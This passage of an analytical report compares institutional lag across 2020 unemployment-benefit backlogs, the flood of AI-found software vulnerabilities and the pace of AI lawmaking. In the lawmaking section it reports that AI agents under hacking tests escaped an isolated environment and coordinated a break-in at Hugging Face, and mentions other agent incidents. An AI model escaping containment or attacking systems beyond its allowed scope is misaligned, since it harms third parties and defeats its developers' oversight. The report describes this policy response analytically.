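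All of these figures come from Department of Labor data. NECN reported the averages, and Maryland Matters reported the Maryland figures in *Data Show Maryland Among Slowest States for Unemployment Benefits*. The figures for the six states (Arizona, Massachusetts, New York, North Carolina, Rhode Island and Tennessee) are from the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2024).

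The six states together made 51 per cent of first payments on time in their worst quarter after March 2020 and 81 per cent in their best. They were still missing the standard in the summer of 2021, although new claims had fallen from 5.3 million in the spring quarter of 2020 to about 560,000. The delays outlasted the surge, as the queueing model in the first section predicts.

The monthly shares need careful reading because they count only people who have received a first payment. Maryland did best in March 2020, when claims had already begun to surge, probably because most new claimants were still waiting and so were not counted. Across the country, 11.7 million people filed claims that month and 1.7 million received a first payment, according to The Century Foundation, a think tank. Later, whenever an office made a first payment to someone who had waited four months, its score for that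 month got worse. An office clearing its backlog could therefore look worse than one that left its oldest claims unprocessed.

The waits were also unequal, which an average would hide. Wisconsin paid 53 per cent of its successful claims within two weeks but took more than five weeks to pay 25 per cent, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Processing Certain Unemployment Insurance Claims* (2020). The auditors examined 268 people who had filed by mid-April and were still unpaid in late June. The agency was responsible for 11 of the 13 weeks these cases took on average. Georgia made half its payments in under three weeks, but a state audit, *GDOL's unemployment insurance pandemic response*, found about 37,400 that took more than 120 days. Simple claims seem to have gone through quickly, while those that needed someone's judgment piled up.

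### What the previous recession would have predicted

The same offices had been through a severe recession a decade earlier. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2022), in *Poor Performance as a Predictable Outcome*, found that states made 88.9 per cent of first payments on time in 1997–2004 and 84.2 per cent in 2005–2012. The national figure fell below the standard in several years between 2009 and 2014. Under this moderate load, the offices slowed somewhat but still made most first payments on time.

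The researchers also estimated that when a state's workload doubled, its on-time share fell by about 2.7 percentage points in 1997–2012 and about 7 points in 2013–2021. If we extend these estimates to a tenfold increase in workload, the share falls by about 9 points using the earlier estimate and 23 using the later one. An analyst in 2012 with fifteen years of data, including the worst recession in decades, would have expected far less trouble than the offices had in 2020.

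Part of the difference may be that delays grow faster as an office nears capacity. But Lachowska and colleagues found that the states had also become slower at ordinary workloads after 2012, which the pandemic can't explain. They measured workload by the number of first payments, so their figures leave out claims stuck in the queue and understate the load on an overwhelmed office.

### A law in days, payments in weeks

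Congress passed the CARES Act on 27 March 2020, one day after the Department of Labor reported the first record week. The act created three temporary programmes. Fifty-three of 59 states and territories signed up to all three within two days, but most took much longer to start paying. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021) gives the average time from the act to a state's first payment:

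| Programme | Average days to first payment |
|---|---|
| $600 a week on top of other benefits | 25 |
| Benefits for the self-employed and others who did not normally qualify | 38 |
| Up to 13 extra weeks for people whose benefits had run out | 50 |

States took between 3 and 111 days to pay their first claimant. Most people waited longer than the first claimant did, so these figures understate the typical delay. At least 6.2 million people waited a month or more for pandemic benefits, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2022).

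The supplement was a flat $600 largely because Congress doubted that the states could calculate a different amount for each person. A worker who had earned $500 a week and qualified for $250 in state benefits would receive $850. About three quarters of unemployed workers qualified for more than they had lost in wages. RAND's *Is the U.S. Stuck with a Fixed Add-On for Unemployment?* (2020) notes that states already calculated each claimant's average weekly wage, but still calls it impractical to top up benefits to a fixed percentage of that wage. The law text *Unemployment Insurance* suggests old software as a plausible reason, since adding the same amount to every payment takes much less reprogramming.

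Congress had made the $600 supplement less accurate so that old computer systems could deliver it, and the simple design seems to have helped. States with modern systems started the other two programmes sooner than states that were still planning to modernize, but they did not start the supplement any sooner.

### Why the offices fell behind

The offices had little spare capacity when the surge began. Federal money for running them depends on their workload, and claims had been unusually low before the pandemic. States lose any of this money they don't spend, so they have no reason to save for a recession. Arizona reported in its plan for the 2020 fiscal year that it had 34 staff to decide disputed claims and needed 54.

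States then hired quickly. The Office of Inspector General examined twelve states, whose staff grew from an average of 816 before the act to almost 3,000 by the end of July, including contractors. But workers across the country filed 57 million new claims between late March and the start of August, compared with 11 million in all of 2019. Weekly claims were about 15 times the 2019 rate and staffing was less than four times its earlier level, so each employee had roughly four times as many new claims. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar increase in the 1960s, but it had five years to adjust.

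The new staff also couldn't do all of the work. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022), an audit of how states ran the new programmes, reports that officials in six states described a shortage of experienced people. A new employee can take a phone call within days, but needs training to decide whether someone quit or was laid off. States had to provide that training remotely because of the virus.

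Seventeen of 50 states told the Office of Inspector General that their computer systems couldn't handle the new programmes. On average, states that had finished modernizing their systems began paying the extra weeks of benefits 15 days sooner than states still planning to modernize, and began paying the self-employed 8 days sooner. These gains are useful but modest compared with the average delays of 50 and 38 days, and the modernized states may also have been better run in other ways.

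States also had to build a new application process for the self-employed programme while claims were arriving, because ordinary benefits rely on wage records from employers, which the self-employed don't have. They had to confirm that each applicant didn't qualify for ordinary benefits, and in doubtful cases the applicant had to file an ordinary claim first. The federal government issued 20 pieces of guidance, some of which reinterpreted points the states thought were settled.

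### Fewer checks and more fraud

States are supposed to compare claims with other records, such as employers' reports of new hires, to catch people who don't qualify. Twenty of 50 states did not make all the required comparisons for the new programmes. Some said their computers couldn't check so many claims. Until the end of 2020, Congress also let self-employed applicants certify their own eligibility without proof of past work.

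The offices also measured their mistakes less. States normally re-examine a random sample of claims to estimate improper payments. The department let them suspend this for three months from April 2020 and move the staff to processing claims. The official rate of improper payments for that fiscal year was 9.17 per cent, the lowest in 18 years, but it left out the first months of the surge. The next year's rate was 18.9 per cent, according to GAO's second audit titled *Unemployment Insurance* (2022). Anyone judging the offices by their error rate would have seen an improvement while their checks on claims were failing.

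GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimated that fraud cost between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 per cent of benefits paid between April 2020 and May 2023. GAO checked a random sample of payments against federal databases for signs of fraud, then used statistical methods to fill in missing results and extend the findings to all payments. The range is a 95 per cent confidence interval, which accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in deciding which payments were fraudulent. GAO used several data sources and further checks to limit those mistakes.

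The Department of Labor thought the estimate was too high. It objected that GAO had extrapolated from a small number of cases and had really measured the risk of fraud (Washington Times, 2023). GAO replied that it had been cautious and might have missed some fraud. A separate audit by the Office of Inspector General gives GAO some support. Using a sample of 214 claimants in California, Georgia, Kentucky and Michigan, the office estimated that 13.8 per cent of the pandemic benefits those states paid in the first six months went to likely fraudsters, compared with an average of 2.8 per cent of their ordinary benefits in the three years before. But that sample was small too, and the auditors had picked the states partly because they seemed risky.

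States had recovered only $1.2 billion of fraudulent payments by the spring of 2023, about 1 per cent of GAO's estimate. The Office of Inspector General argued that the government should have set a clear start date for each programme to give states time to put controls in place. Waiting would have hurt people already struggling to pay for food and rent, but it might also have saved some time later, because false claims joined the same queues as real ones. The auditors of the four states linked the suspicious cases in their sample to 951 claims in 28 states.

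### Why some states did better

On 1 November 2020, only North Dakota, Rhode Island and Wyoming were meeting the 87 per cent standard, according to Route Fifty's *Unemployment Payments Weeks Late in Nearly Every State* (2020). All three have small populations, but so does South Dakota, which made 18.8 per cent of its first payments on time. One applicant there filed in early May, spent her savings and borrowed from her family before she found another job in August.

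Lighter workloads don't explain the differences very well either. In a household survey covering most of 2020, 22 per cent of adults in Vermont had applied for benefits and 84 per cent of those had received them, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In Utah, only 11 per cent had applied and 67 per cent of those had received them. But states have different rules about who qualifies, and the survey doesn't show how long people waited.

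Lachowska and colleagues found that, after adjusting for workload, several small states, including North Dakota and Wyoming, were average or worse over 1997–2021, while California looked excellent. But their adjustment uses the total number of payments rather than payments per employee. It treats California's normal number of payments like a surge to that number in Wyoming, even though California has far more staff, so it probably makes small states look worse than they are.

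The evidence on whether money helped is weak. New York spent $323 million, 95 per cent of its federal grants, on staffing between April 2020 and September 2021 and consistently missed the standard. Rhode Island spent 38 per cent of its grants on staffing and generally met it. States with the worst backlogs had the most reason to hire, so the comparison doesn't show that hiring was useless.

The evidence for preparation is stronger, mainly because the modernized states started the new programmes sooner. But good performance before the pandemic was a poor predictor of performance during the surge. Arizona, New York, Rhode Island and Tennessee all met the standard in the two quarters before the surge, with New York at 93 per cent and Tennessee at 95 and 96. Of the four, only Rhode Island generally continued to meet it.

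### A surge of claims compared with a new technology

Most of the work in 2020 was familiar, because staff already knew how to judge an ordinary claim and the law set the payments. An office facing a new technology may first have to find out what the problem is, as the nuclear reviewers did with large reactor cores. The slow payments of 2020 are good evidence of what happens when an institution runs out of people and computing power, but we can learn little from them about how long it would take to work out a new rule.

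The programme for the self-employed is a closer comparison, because the states had to build something new. This took them 38 days on average, but Congress had already decided who qualified and agreed to pay for it, and the states started with very weak checks.

The surge was also much more sudden than most technological change. If claims had risen fifteenfold over ten years, states could have trained staff and replaced their software, so they would probably handle slower growth to the same level better than they handled the surge in 2020. But new claims fell within months, and the offices could start to catch up. They would not get that relief if a technology kept adding to their work.

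## Handling software vulnerabilities as AI finds more of them, 2024–2026

The people who fix security flaws in software have had no such relief. Reports of new flaws were already growing quickly before 2026, when AI models began finding flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them. But AI can also check reports and write fixes, so it can do some of the extra work it creates.

### From report to installed fix

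A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could use, for example to read private data. The person who finds one normally reports it privately to the software's maintainer and waits before publishing the details.

| Step | Who does it | Time normally allowed before the recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm and fix the flaw | The maintainer, which may be a company or a few volunteers | 90 days from the private report |
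| List it in the public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) | One of several hundred organizations that can issue CVE numbers, often the software's own vendor | Usually when the fix comes out |
| Add a severity score and a list of affected products ("enrichment") | The National Vulnerability Database, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | No general deadline |
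| Install the fix | Users and system administrators | 30 to 45 days before the finder publishes full details |

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to establish the 90-day limit. Project Zero (2019) reported that between February 2015 and July 2019, maintainers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85 per cent) within 90 days. They fixed another 238 during a two-week extension.

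Project Zero later gave users 30 extra days to install the update if the maintainer had fixed the flaw by the deadline (Willis, 2025). Willis pointed out in iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* that a flaw isn't fixed for users until they install the update. The 30 days is an allowance, not a measured installation time, since some users install an update within hours and others never do.

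### The database backlog

The CVE catalogue gained about 29,000 entries in 2023, 40,000 in 2024 and 48,000 in 2025. It gained 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* (2026).

NIST's backlog began in early 2024, well before the jump in 2026. NIST said at the time that growing volume and a change in support from other agencies had contributed to it. The staff then sped up, enriching nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year (NIST, 2026). The backlog still grew, as the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). At its 2025 rate, NIST could have enriched only about 37 per cent of the entries that arrived by mid-November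 2026.

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw it lists. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to be using, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software such as programs that control networks. It aims to enrich the first group within one business day, according to AlgeriaTech's *What NIST actually changed* (2026). NIST still lists all other flaws but does not schedule them for enrichment. It also moved every backlogged entry published before 1 March into the unscheduled group, so most of the backlog left the queue unanalysed.

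The lag therefore became very short for a few flaws and indefinite for most. Someone who measured only the entries NIST finished would see an improvement.

This may do less harm than it seems, because attackers use only a small share of known flaws. VulnCheck counted 1,363 exploited flaws among the 100,000 entries. NIST also announced what it was dropping and lets users ask for a particular entry by email. That is much better than what the unemployment offices did, which was to quietly skip required comparisons. But NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some important flaws. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organization that issued the CVE number has supplied one. That organization is often the vendor, so many flaws no longer get an independent score.

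NIST chose these rules when submissions were nearly a third above the previous year. By November the catalogue had added more than twice as many entries as in all of 2025, so most of the acceleration came after NIST redesigned its process.

### Machine-written reports

The curl project, whose volunteers maintain a widely used tool for transferring data, paid a bounty to people who reported real vulnerabilities. With a chatbot, anyone could produce a convincing report in seconds, but a maintainer who knew the code still had to check it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 were real. The project ended the bounty in January 2026 to remove the incentive to send bad reports. A software project can shorten its queue by no longer paying for reports, but an unemployment office can't discourage applications without defeating its purpose.

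Later AI-written reports were more accurate but still took a lot of work to check. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched a service that scans open-source software and sends its findings to participating projects without human review. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six, all of low severity, and not yet decided on the other nine. That is about three false alarms for every confirmed flaw, though 25 decisions at one project are a small sample.

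### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in June.

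Anthropic itself also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from its public dashboard as quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November figures come from the same dashboard (Anthropic 2026) and include findings from other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
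|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Most of the possible flaws are unconfirmed. By May, security researchers had checked 1,752 that the model rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real and agreed with the high or critical rating for 62.4 per cent. By November they had checked 6,376 findings of all severities and judged 94.2 per cent real. That figure includes flaws others had already reported and flaws the maintainer was unlikely to fix, so it overstates the share of reports that were useful.

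Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch tripled, even though the share that had been patched rose.

Anthropic said in May that high- or critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but this can't be the typical wait for all the reports. In a steady queue, the number of outstanding cases equals weekly arrivals multiplied by the average wait in weeks. With 149 arrivals a week, a two-week wait would leave about 300 reports outstanding, not 4,458. The average most likely covered only flaws that maintainers had already patched, which in a programme a few weeks old were necessarily the quick ones. The unemployment offices' monthly scores had the same problem.

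By 2 November, maintainers had had at least 164 days to act on each of the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May. They had fixed at most 39 per cent of them, assuming all 629 patches were for those reports. By comparison, 85 per cent of the flaws Project Zero reported were fixed within 90 days.

The comparison is unfair to the maintainers in some ways. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of its early reports without checking them, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Project Zero reports only serious flaws, and it has often reported them to large companies with paid security staff. Anthropic may also have missed some unannounced patches. The figures still show that fast fixes were far from normal, but they don't show that the same maintainers have slowed down.

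In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, a narrower measure than the 629 patches on the dashboard. It also credited Anthropic with 442 of the 93,450 CVE entries published by 9 November, or 0.5 per cent. Glasswing's open-source work therefore explains very little of the growth in CVE entries so far, although many of its findings haven't been published yet.

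### The queue before the queue

Many findings had not reached a maintainer by November. Anthropic pays six outside firms to reproduce each possible flaw and write a report, and it describes this human review as the slowest step. The reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws by then, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after review. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

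Anthropic also held back some reports. In March 2026, before Glasswing began, it promised in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) to pace its reports to what maintainers could absorb. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Slower reporting protects maintainers from overload, but it protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. VulnCheck found that duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 on 8 September to 1,670 on 2 November. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the duplicates probably didn't all appear in those eight weeks. Even so, they suggest different people and models often find the same flaws.

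### Where AI sped up the response

Companies fixing their own software patched vulnerabilities much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic also reported that business customers had used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week for the open-source reports. Anthropic was promoting a product, and the businesses' flaws may have been easier to fix, but it plausibly attributes the difference to companies being able to change their own code at once, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer.

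The number of flaws Microsoft fixed grew on a similar scale. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the company fixed an average of about 100 a month in 2025. In October 2026 it fixed more than 1,400, more than in all of 2025, and by November its total for 2026 had passed 5,100. These counts show that a large company can find and fix far more flaws than it used to, but they don't show how long each flaw went unfixed.

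Volunteers have started using AI too. In May 2026 a contributor to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) wrote that maintainers were using language models to develop fixes and write public notices about them. The developers of OpenSSH, a common tool for logging in to remote computers, decided to release updates more often instead of saving them up, because different researchers kept finding the same flaws. They could drop their usual schedule when they had a reason to, as Mexican schools could when setting their prices.

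Human review of an AI-written fix is also partly a choice. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing and testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). These customers get patches sooner but have to test them themselves.

AI can therefore already do much of the reading and writing of code. People still have to decide whether a report describes a real danger and whether a fix will break something else, though better models might take over more of that work. The poor results at curl show why maintainers aren't yet willing to skip these checks.

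### Shorter deadlines

Vulnerability finders have responded by giving maintainers less time. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced Project Zero's new limits in November, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later.

| Finder | Old deadline for a fix | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 for installation if the maintainer met the deadline | 90 days in all from 13 November 2026; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 |
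| Anthropic, high- and critical-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days for reports from January 2027 |
| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days for reports from January 2027 |

Both organizations argue that a flaw is now less likely to stay secret. Silvanovich adds that attackers can work out a flaw almost immediately from its patch, so keeping the details quiet while users install it gives them a false sense of safety. By 2028 a maintainer and its users will have a combined 30 days, instead of up to 120, to fix a flaw and install the patch.

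Project Zero's workload had also grown, from a few flaws a year in some products to several a week, and it often had to negotiate with vendors over whether a flaw was really fixed. Under the new policy, it will publish on the set day whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw, which lets it automate the process. Congress had similarly given up precision for speed when it chose a flat $600 unemployment supplement.

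A shorter deadline doesn't guarantee faster fixes. Vendors warned Project Zero that an immediate cut could push them to fix its reports before more serious ones, or lead some to give up on meeting the deadline, so the team is shortening it in stages. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects volunteer maintainers to burn out. Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws already past the old limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). The shorter limits don't start until 2027, so nobody knows yet whether they work.

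### Installing the fix

A company that controls its software's updates can install fixes very quickly. In October 2026 a researcher showed that several of the digital certificates browsers use to check a website's identity were unsafe. According to Hackaday, Chrome's developers pushed out a block within two hours and Mozilla's within three. Other software that relied on those certificates could not be fixed as quickly.

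Hospitals, banks and power stations have to test a fix on their own systems, then find a time when they can take equipment out of service. AI can help with the testing, but can't make it safe to restart a hospital's systems in the middle of the day. Anthropic will negotiate longer timelines for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and Project Zero will still make occasional exceptions for hardware.

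Suppose a fix takes the full 90 days and installation takes another 30. If AI made fixing ten times faster, the fix would take nine days, but the total would fall only from 120 days to 39.

Governments can order faster patching. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, replaced its fixed deadlines for federal agencies with a system based on risk, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). When attackers began using a flaw in OpenSSH that November, CISA gave agencies three days to patch it.

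Faster patching may mean less testing. After a series of outages at banks, airlines and other businesses in November 2026, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026) cited experts who said hurried patching was a likely cause. One said that emergency patches were going into core systems within hours, often without full testing. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a similar warning from former security officials.

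The evidence for this is still thin. US officials said nothing so far connected the outages, and a bank regulator called the one at JPMorgan Chase an isolated incident. Microsoft's worldwide outage that month did come from a faulty fix, but Hackaday notes that the company had installed it in July and that it ran without trouble for three months. Microsoft had tested the fix on smaller machines than the ones that later failed, so longer testing might not have caught the fault without bigger machines.

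## AI lawmaking, 2021–2026

Chrome's developers could block unsafe certificates within two hours because one company controls the browser. Lawmakers need a majority, and often the agreement of a second chamber or a president, to require anything. AI was also advancing faster in 2026 than when they began writing rules for it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

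### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, while the European Parliament and the national governments were still working on the bill. A model that can both write poems and screen job applicants has no single intended use, so it fitted the scheme badly.

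EU lawmakers amended the AI bill to cover general-purpose models. National governments had begun discussing these models before ChatGPT appeared, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the companies that make them. Negotiators agreed on the final rules that December, after France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding ones. Makers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, its maker must normally also test it for severe risks and report serious incidents.

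| Date | Step | Months since proposal | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 | No |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the text | 32 | No |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 | Not yet |
| February 2025 | First bans apply | 45 | Yes |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | 51 | Yes, but the Commission can't yet enforce them |
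| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 63 | Yes |
| December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems begin | 79 (originally 63) | Yes |
| August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products begin | 87 (originally 75) | Yes |

Negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models 12 months after ChatGPT's release. The duties began 32 months after the release, and the Commission could fine companies for breaking them after 44. The EU would have taken longer without a bill already in progress. If it had started from nothing in November 2022 and again needed 39 months, the Act would have entered into force around the end of February 2026.

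The rapid pace of AI doesn't seem to have made the EU legislate unusually fast. The EU's data protection regulation took 52 months from proposal to entry into force, and its Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, took 23. The AI Act took longer than the second but less time than the first. These are only three laws, and they differ a lot in scope.

### Eight months to postpone it

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. It delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and by 12 months for AI inside products such as medical devices.

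The EU therefore took about 39 months to make the Act and about eight to postpone part of it. We would expect some difference, because moving a date is much easier than agreeing on what AI developers must do. The August deadline also helped speed up the postponement. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed over how to treat products already covered by safety law, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the pressure the deadline put on them to finish.

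The official purpose of the delay was to reduce the burden on companies and deal with problems in putting the Act into practice, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One of those problems was late technical standards. The Act sets general goals, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and technical standards specify how a company can meet them. Regulators presume that a company following the official standard complies with that part of the law. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Commission's own guidance on which systems count as high-risk was still a draft when the postponement was published, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

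The delay thus came partly from specialised work that legislators couldn't do, much as a shortage of trained staff held up the Controlled Materials Plan. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once the standards and guidance were ready, or by the new dates at the latest. The Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice in 2027.

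If the length of the tasks that coding agents can complete kept tripling every year, it would more than quadruple during the extra 16 months. The postponement didn't affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models or most of the Act's transparency rules, which took effect in August 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that two nonprofits investigated and found that roughly 700 agents had coordinated the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible.

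| Date | Response | Days since disclosure | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility | 5 | No |
| 21–23 July | Members of Congress introduce safety bills | 5–7 | Only if they become law |
| August | Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | 16–46 | Yes, OpenAI |
| By the end of August | OpenAI says it has halted a major training run | at most 46 | No |
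| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | 75 | No |
| 4 October | President Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force | 80 | No |
| 5 November | The Justice Department announces its own task force | 112 | No |
| 3 December | The Accord's signatories set their first deadlines | 140 | No |

OpenAI could change its own plans quickly because it didn't need anyone else's consent. It also isolated its test environments more tightly. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. By then its agents had been involved in other incidents, so the July attack can be only part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals had similar standards, which is a good reason to doubt that voluntary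 pauses will last.

The bills came almost as fast, but a single member of Congress can introduce one. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It would also let the government order a shutdown (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

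Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers of the most capable models publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside audits. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, a week after the disclosure, but they had published a draft on 4 June. The draft covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it, so the sponsors split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven of the resulting bills cleared one committee in July, but none had reached the full House by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, assigned to a different committee, was still waiting for a hearing. Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, called the process "frustratingly slow".

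According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), his Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill in November and might go ahead without him. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. Besides this fixed lag, there is a queue for drafting. The House office that helps members draft bills has 61 lawyers and received 5,623 requests in the first 60 days of the current Congress, 72 per cent more than two years before. More recently, it has also had to deal with AI-drafted bills that cite laws incorrectly.

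### Inquiries and the White House Accord

Alabama's attorney general set a deadline of 14 September for records of the attack, the testing that led to it and OpenAI's safety measures. He could demand them within weeks because he was enforcing an existing law against deceptive trade practices.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces similar federal law, also opened an investigation of several AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), published at the end of October, describes the investigation as recent and links it to the wave of AI break-ins that included the attack on Hugging Face. The law firm expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. In August, twenty House Democrats asked the Speaker for open hearings with the heads of the leading AI companies.

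The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI, is 308 words long. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have a committee of independent directors read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, these four commitments added little to what leading companies had already promised. The companies' agreement to meet regularly might matter more, according to the newsletter, because it could let them cooperate on safety with less risk of breaking antitrust law.

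Even these promises take months to put into practice. On 3 December the companies agreed to have the internal team and outside auditor in place by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, four months after signing. David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, said in October that new generations of models were arriving weeks apart (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation*, 2026). If he is right, several generations could appear before the committee first meets.

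The Super Intelligence Force is a group of senior officials who are supposed to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. The Justice Department's task force is meant to stop foreign governments and criminals from misusing American AI. Neither puts new duties on AI developers.

### State laws and the British institute

California already had a law on the most capable AI models when the attack happened. The state's first bill, introduced in February 2024, passed the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He signed a narrower law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents. These duties began about 12 months after the second bill was introduced and 23 months after the first. New York's law,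 signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has one too.

These laws bind companies and came much faster than the EU's high-risk duties, although they cover far less. The White House has tried to stop states from making such laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous. The first draft of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on model development for three years, but Trahan's rewritten version would override only state rules weaker than its own.

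Britain set up an expert body instead. The government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, 11 months after ChatGPT's release. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, could recruit researchers and start testing models without waiting for a new law. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on companies' cooperation.

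### Lag by type of response

| Response | Starting point | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's admission | Hugging Face's disclosure | 5 days |
| Alabama's subpoena | Hugging Face's disclosure | 16–46 days |
| White House Accord | Hugging Face's disclosure | 75 days |
| British institute | ChatGPT | 11 months |
| California's law takes effect | ChatGPT | 37 months |
| EU duties on general-purpose models begin | ChatGPT | 32 months |
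| Commission can enforce those duties | ChatGPT | 44 months |

The starting points differ in clarity, since a hacking attack is a much more definite event than the release of a chatbot. Still, the table fits the expected pattern, in which statements and voluntary bodies come within weeks or months and new duties take years.

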